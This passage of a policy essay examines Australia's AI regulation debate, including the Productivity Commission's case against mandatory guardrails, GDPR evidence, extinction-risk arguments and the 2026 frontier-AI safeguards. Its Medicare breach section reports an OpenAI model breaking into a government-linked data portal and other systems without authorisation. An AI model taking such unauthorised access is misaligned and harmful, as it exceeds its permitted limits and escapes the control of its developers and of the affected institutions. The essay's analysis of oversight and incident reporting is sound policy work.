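The Commission also objected that the guardrails regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, and so would not directly prevent harm. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, replied that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that they make the "application of any existing laws extremely difficult". Age discrimination is already illegal, for example, but a job applicant whom an employer's software rejects because of her age may not know that software made the decision or have any way to find out why.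 Rules on disclosure and record-keeping could give her the evidence she needs to use the existing law.

The Commission accepted that the guardrails might solve some liability problems, but considered them too rigid as a general solution because they would be unnecessary for high-risk uses where liability is already clear and insufficient for some others. This is a good argument against applying all ten duties everywhere, but it is less convincing against the few duties that produce evidence, since a law that prohibits an outcome does little for people who cannot prove it occurred.

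Finally, the Commission argued that new, untested rules for the whole economy would increase uncertainty and discourage investment. But two of its witnesses were mainly complaining that the government's plans were unclear or delayed. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know the timeline for the guardrails and how the government would define high-risk uses. AIIA, a technology industry association, said delays in finalising the law had caused businesses to "wait and see". A pause with no end date would not have addressed either complaint. The Commission's better suggestion was for the government to commit explicitly to using AI-specific law only as a last resort, which would at least tell businesses what to expect.

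### The evidence from European privacy law

Wood told the Press Club that broad technology regulation had reduced innovation, digital jobs and investment overseas. The Commission's main evidence was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It cited studies of what happened after the law took effect:

- Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that European firms reduced their data storage by 26% relative to American firms.
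- Jia and colleagues (2021) found that venture investment in European technology firms fell by 24% relative to the United States.
- Koski and Valmari (2020) found that the profits of data-intensive European firms fell by 1.9 percentage points relative to American ones.
- Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the number of new apps entering the market fell by half.

The costs were also higher for small firms relative to their size. The Commission acknowledged that most of this evidence is short-term, so the effects may have faded as firms adapted. Changes in market concentration might explain part of the results. But many American firms also had to comply with the GDPR, so comparisons with the United States may understate its effects.

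These figures measure the law's drawbacks, not whether it was worthwhile. A privacy law is partly meant to make firms keep less data, so a fall in storage may mean the law is working. Some of the missing apps might have been useful, and others might have made money by misusing personal information.

The GDPR is also largely technology-neutral in the Commission's own terms, rather than an AI law, because it protects personal data whatever technology a business uses. The studies support the Commission's warning that broad laws with many procedures can be expensive, but they do not show that AI-specific laws are worse than technology-neutral ones. The 24% figure does not predict the cost of the Australian guardrails, which would have applied to high-risk uses and general-purpose models, not to almost every business that handles personal data.

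### What other countries have done

The Commission surveyed the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, to see whether there was an international approach that Australia could follow. It found no consensus as of December 2025:

| AI-specific law | Where | Share of OECD GDP |
|---|---|---|
| None passed | 14 countries, including Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and, at federal level, the United States | 49% |
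| Passed, but narrow | Japan; the US states of California, Texas and Utah | 16% |
| Passed and broad | 22 members of the European Union, South Korea; the US state of Colorado | 35% |

The Commission divided American GDP among the states according to their laws. Weighting countries by GDP makes broad regulation look less common than it is, since 23 of the 38 countries have a broad AI law. But 22 of those 23 share one law, the EU's AI Act, so they did not reach that position independently.

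In July 2026 the EU postponed that law's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties are the closest foreign equivalent to the Australian guardrails. The delay suggests they were harder to introduce than European lawmakers had expected, which helps the Commission's case. It also means direct evidence of their effects will come later.

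Britain is a more useful comparison for the Commission's approach, because it too has relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights described the resulting legal landscape as "patchy and confused" in its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that gaps between regulators left some people without redress. Like ADM+S, it was concerned that AI systems are opaque and that people often do not know when AI affects them. It also thought that developers could too easily pass liability to the businesses that use their systems.

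Two months later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's oversight of frontier AI, including the lack of statutory powers to examine models and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. A review of individual uses of AI could easily miss these gaps because they concern the control of models.

Australia's position has also changed. In July 2026 the government set up an office to design and legislate national AI standards, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. In its *Australian AI Update*, the law firm White & Case took the wider plan as a sign that the government now thought AI needed "purpose-built regulation".

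### How far the gap analyses had got

By December 2025, the health department, the TGA and Treasury had completed reviews. The Reserve Bank and the financial regulator APRA were monitoring AI but had not announced public reviews. Under the National AI Plan, regulators are to report any gaps in the law to the AI Safety Institute, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

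Treasury had found that consumers have the same legal protections for AI products as for other goods and services, with only minor points to clarify. But in July 2026, Rowland and colleagues announced that the government would examine further options in consumer law. They were concerned about "surveillance pricing", in which shops use personal data to set prices, and about AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf. A gap analysis can evidently become outdated within about a year, so agencies would have to keep repeating it.

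Most of the ministers' other priorities were also unfinished. They promised to legislate a "digital duty of care", which would require AI companies to design for safety and address potential harms. They were still consulting on privacy and had yet to develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. Workplace safety was a topic for a forum of government, employers and unions. The government announced its frontier AI safeguards before finishing much of the work that the Commission wanted done first.

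Wood did not comment on this change of direction in her next major speech on regulation, *Regulating for growth* (Wood, 2026), which she gave to a conference of competition and energy regulators on 7 August. She mentioned AI only as a way to speed up regulators' own work, such as reviewing planning documents. But parts of her general argument apply to AI law. She again criticised governments that answer each new problem with a new rule, and wanted them to offset every new regulatory burden with a reduction elsewhere.

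Wood did not oppose paying for protection against rare events. She gave the example of a stockpile of protective equipment, which the Commission had calculated would be worth its cost if a major supply disruption happened at least once every 55 years. The Commission's AI inquiry did not include a similar calculation for the guardrails.

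## Catastrophic risk, the AI Safety Institute and the government's decisions

The Commission's test, which compares AI with a realistic alternative, is little help with the risk that AI systems could escape human control and kill much or all of humanity. Wood discussed this risk in her interview with Walker around the middle of 2026, before Australians learned that an OpenAI model had broken into a government website.

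### Wood on extinction risk

Walker asked Wood for the most plausible reason why treating AI-specific law as a last resort could turn out to be wrong. She said the approach would have limitations if AI caused harms that "sit outside those standard regulatory frameworks". She acknowledged that the whole approach, including the gap analyses, treated AI "as a normal technology".

The phrase "normal technology" comes from an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their sense, a normal technology spreads slowly and stays under the control of human institutions. Walker's alternative was that AI might be more like a new species, autonomous and developing very fast. Wood took this seriously because quite a few credible people were warning about it. She agreed with the American writer Derek Thompson that AI could be both normal and abnormal, but placed Australia's regulatory response in the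 normal category.

Part of Wood's reasoning was that businesses adopt new technology slowly. This is a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs and productivity. It is much less relevant to catastrophic risk, because a dangerous model could cause harm from its developer's own computers before any business had adopted it.

Wood also drew on a speech by Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in the Australian Government, who argued that economists should give more weight to extinction risks. She concluded from it that if the probability of catastrophe is significant, governments should take sensible steps to reduce it. But she said this does not determine how much to spend. She recalled that experts' estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity range from almost zero to about 40%.

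A hypothetical example shows why the argument favours cheap precautions. Australia produces about $2.67 trillion a year, so a catastrophe that ended a century of output at that level would cost $267 trillion, if future losses count as much as present ones. A policy that reduced the probability of such a catastrophe by one in a million would be worth $267 million. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so the calculation can't be used to set a budget. Wood thought the steps open to Australia, such as a safety institute and work with other countries, cost so little that they were "almost certainly going to be worth it". She found it much harder to say whether the United States should pause AI development, because the costs would also be very large.

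Wood rejected the idea that an Australian AI Act would protect against extinction. She said the danger would arise overseas and "we will get taken out in the crossfire". An Act, she argued, would burden Australian businesses without changing where the danger came from. She thought the main responsibility lay with the countries where the developers operate, and that formal international agreements would probably be necessary. She compared the problem most closely to climate change, where every country is tempted to let others bear the cost.

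### The case for binding rules

Many people who wanted binding rules also wanted an AI safety institute. In 2024 a Senate committee on AI called for "new whole-of-economy, dedicated legislation" on high-risk uses, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. Pocock, a committee member, wrote in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* that the committee had also heard strong evidence for a national AI safety centre. A year later, groups concerned with catastrophic risk told the Commission's inquiry that they wanted dedicated legislation sooner than the Commission did.

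Wood and these groups therefore agreed that the government should have its own experts on dangerous AI, but they disagreed about whether those experts could do enough without new laws.

Wood's argument against an Act is strong if the Act puts duties on every Australian business that uses AI, because a hospital in Perth, for example, can't do much about a model that escapes from a laboratory in California. The argument is weaker against a narrow law aimed at developers. Neither such a law nor an Australian institute would prevent extinction on its own, but Wood supported an institute because it would contribute something at low cost, and a narrow law could do the same.

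Her comparison with climate change also provides some support for legislation. Countries carry out climate agreements largely through their own laws. If Australia agreed with other governments that developers must let outsiders test their most capable models, it would need some way to require this of companies doing business in Australia.

The Human Technology Institute's *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* argued that being merely a "regulation taker" would not serve Australia, and set out a "third way" for regulating AI. Australia's size limits what it can demand of foreign developers, as the Commission argued in 2024. But some demands are very easy for a developer to meet, such as telling the government when a model has broken into an Australian computer system.

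Wood told Walker that the institute could help establish how real the risks are, for example by finding out whether people ask AI models about bioweapons and how the models respond. Developers hold most of that information, so an institute with no legal power to obtain it depends on what they choose to share.

### The institute and the National AI Plan

The government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2025. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the ministers responsible, Ayres and Charlton, said the institute would evaluate new AI capabilities, share information, publish research and work with similar institutes overseas. It would also advise the government on where legislation might need updating. The announcement included no budget and no mention of a power to compel developers to hand over models or data. The ministers said the institute would be able to ensure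 that AI companies comply with Australian law, but didn't explain how.

Tim Ayres had by then replaced Husic as industry minister. Fourteen months after the industry department had judged existing laws inadequate, Ayres and Charlton wrote that Australia "already has strong, adaptive laws" on consumer rights, online safety and competition.

The announcement had wide appeal. Mark Anderson, national security officer at Microsoft Australia, said independent and expert advice would be critical to creating effective AI rules, according to The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*.

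The National AI Plan followed in early December. It relied first on existing laws and regulators, with the institute helping to find gaps, an approach close to what the Commission had recommended in August. In April 2026 the government replied to the 2024 Senate committee, describing AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, similar to electricity and the internet (Australian Government, 2026). Wood had used the same comparison, and it fits the view of AI as a normal technology.

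The institute took time to get started. Wood described it as newly launched in her interview. On 22 July, eight months after the announcement, Fraser (2026), writing for the research centre ADM+S, referred to the "recent appointment" of its general manager.

### The Prime Minister's standards and King's response

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that the government would legislate national standards for AI. He set up an Office of AI in his department to draft them. ACS's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* reported that he warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies".

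Most of the standards concerned data centres. As Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, explained, large data centres would have to:

- underwrite their own new power supply;
- pay the full cost of connecting to the grid;
- reduce their electricity use when the grid needs it;
- use water as efficiently as possible.

The government also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. It expected to legislate the standards in early 2027 and said they would provide a consistent framework for large data centres and AI training.

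In *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions*, Stephen King (2026) welcomed the speech as a landmark because it treated data centres, the training of models and the use of AI as separate problems. He said the government's policy on the use of AI was to "review and adapt", checking existing laws and filling the gaps. The Commission strongly supported this approach, and King thought it "naïve" to try to cover every harm and benefit of AI in a single set of laws.

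King also supported the Office of AI, because AI policy spans several departments. He accepted legislated standards for data centres as long as they were "targeted and proportionate". Like Wood, he wanted Australia to work with other countries. He called for international agreements on the standards and availability of AI models, partly because the United States had recently moved to limit access to its most advanced models.

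ACS called the same speech a "significant policy pivot". Both descriptions are reasonable. The government was now willing to write laws specifically for the AI industry, but the new rules were mainly about electricity, water and copyright. They did not revive the ten guardrails or require businesses to do anything new before using a chatbot. At this stage the government had departed from the Commission's general preference for technology-neutral law, but had not abandoned the Commission's advice on the use of AI.

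### The Medicare breach

The larger change followed the kind of incident that Wood's approach handles least well. In June 2026 an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Business Standard, 2026) reported that the model had not obtained sensitive personal data. It also mentioned other break-ins by OpenAI models, including one at the AI company Hugging Face. Richard Marles, the Deputy Prime Minister, considered the effect on government systems minor but called the access and the delay "completely unacceptable", according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

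The breach supports part of Wood's argument, because the danger came from an overseas developer and duties on Australian businesses would not have stopped it. The breach also shows the weakness of reviewing one use of AI at a time, since the model could reach an Australian system without any Australian organisation using it.

Parliament was already examining AI when the breach became public. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reported that both houses had resolved on 20 August to establish a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. In a joint statement for the opposition, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026) said they were pleased that the government had backed their initiative.

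The committee sent Albanese a letter of early advice on 12 October. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted Australian security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. One senator worried about political interference, amid accusations that the government had vetted the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026).

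Walker had suggested to Wood a similar bargain, in which Australia would host part of Anthropic's training in return for early access to its models. Wood called this "a fairly long bow" as a reason for the government to invest in data centres. She also doubted that Australia would ever have enough of the world's computing power to use it as leverage. The committee's version required no subsidy, but it would still work only if developers wanted to train models in Australia badly enough to accept the condition.

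OpenAI apologised to the committee. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model accesses the internet improperly. He also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents in Australia. OpenAI's support makes it hard to argue that a reporting duty alone would drive developers away, but it doesn't show how they would respond to stricter rules.

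### The safety regulator

On 10 November, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier AI companies and a new regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Companies would have to let independent evaluators examine their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. They would also have to publish their safety frameworks, according to White, and the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute, whose founding announcement had not mentioned any enforcement powers.

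The safeguards partly address Wood's objection about models built abroad. Xinhua reported that they would apply to every frontier company operating in Australia, wherever it trains its models. If a company with Australian customers and revenue failed to report an incident during training overseas, Australia could penalise it. Australia would have far less power over a developer with no Australian business, or over copies of a model that anyone can download.

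With a law of this kind, the government could have learned about the Medicare breach months earlier, and outside evaluation might find dangerous behaviour before a model causes harm. The law could not stop a determined foreign developer from building a dangerous model, and Wood's claim that Australia cannot protect itself against extinction on its own still looks right. But she was judging an AI Act by whether it would prevent the worst possible outcome, and the November safeguards would also be useful against much smaller incidents.

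The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach. One was to consider making developers report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The review also recommended criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and a new "failure to prevent" offence, according to Business Standard. A company could commit this offence if it did not take reasonable steps to stop a model it created from causing harm. That would help when a model breaks into a system without anyone telling it to, because there may be no human hacker to prosecute.

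The rapid review was in effect a gap analysis carried out after the harm. It found existing arrangements inadequate, and the Commission's test allows AI-specific law in that situation. The proposed offence also resembles the outcomes-based law that the Commission prefers, because it focuses on harm and lets companies decide which precautions are reasonable. The testing and security duties are closer to the 2024 guardrails, but they would apply to a small number of developers instead of every organisation that uses AI in a high-risk setting.

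The Joint Select Committee delivered its final report in late November, with more than 40 recommendations. It supported a safety regulator, noting that Albanese had already announced one, and proposed a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI, Dynamic Business reported. It also recommended a mechanism to ensure that Australian creators are paid when companies train AI on their work, with penalties for non-compliance. This went further than the Commission, which had wanted to monitor copyright for three years before considering a change. The recommendations were not binding, and the government had yet to decide which to adopt.

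### How much the Commission influenced the government

The National AI Plan came out about a week before the commissioners signed the Commission's final report, so any influence the Commission had on the plan must have come through its earlier work, especially the August interim report and the Economic Reform Roundtable.

The timing suggests that the Commission influenced the government. It advised a pause on mandatory guardrails on 5 August, and within four months the government had a plan without them. Chalmers had commissioned the inquiry to find ways to raise productivity, so the advice went to a minister already looking for growth. The advice also gave the government a respectable economic reason to drop a proposal that business groups disliked.

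Other evidence suggests the Commission played a smaller role. Wood told Walker that regulators were already reviewing their laws when the Commission recommended that they do so. The minister who had launched the guardrails had been replaced, and his successor may have taken a different view even without the Commission's advice. No minister's account or internal document has established which of these factors mattered most.

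The government also disagreed with the Commission's chair on copyright. According to ACS's *Copyright reform could power local AI industry*, Wood told the Press Club in August 2025 that Australia was in the "worst of possible worlds" on AI and local data, and that copyright reform could help Australian companies compete. A few months later, the government ruled out the possible copyright exception, which was among the proposals that had attracted the most attention. The government seems to have taken the Commission's advice when it was politically suitable.

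The decisions of 2026 had other causes. In July, Albanese spoke of global instability, sovereignty and the need to build public confidence. In November, the immediate cause was the Medicare breach. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) also described growing global unease after hacking incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. The opposition had pushed for a parliamentary inquiry before the breach became public.

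The Commission may still have influenced the form of the November safeguards, which target frontier developers and leave most everyday uses of AI to existing law, as it had advised. But the government was responding to a break-in by one developer's model, so it had an obvious reason to start with developers and might have written equally narrow rules anyway.
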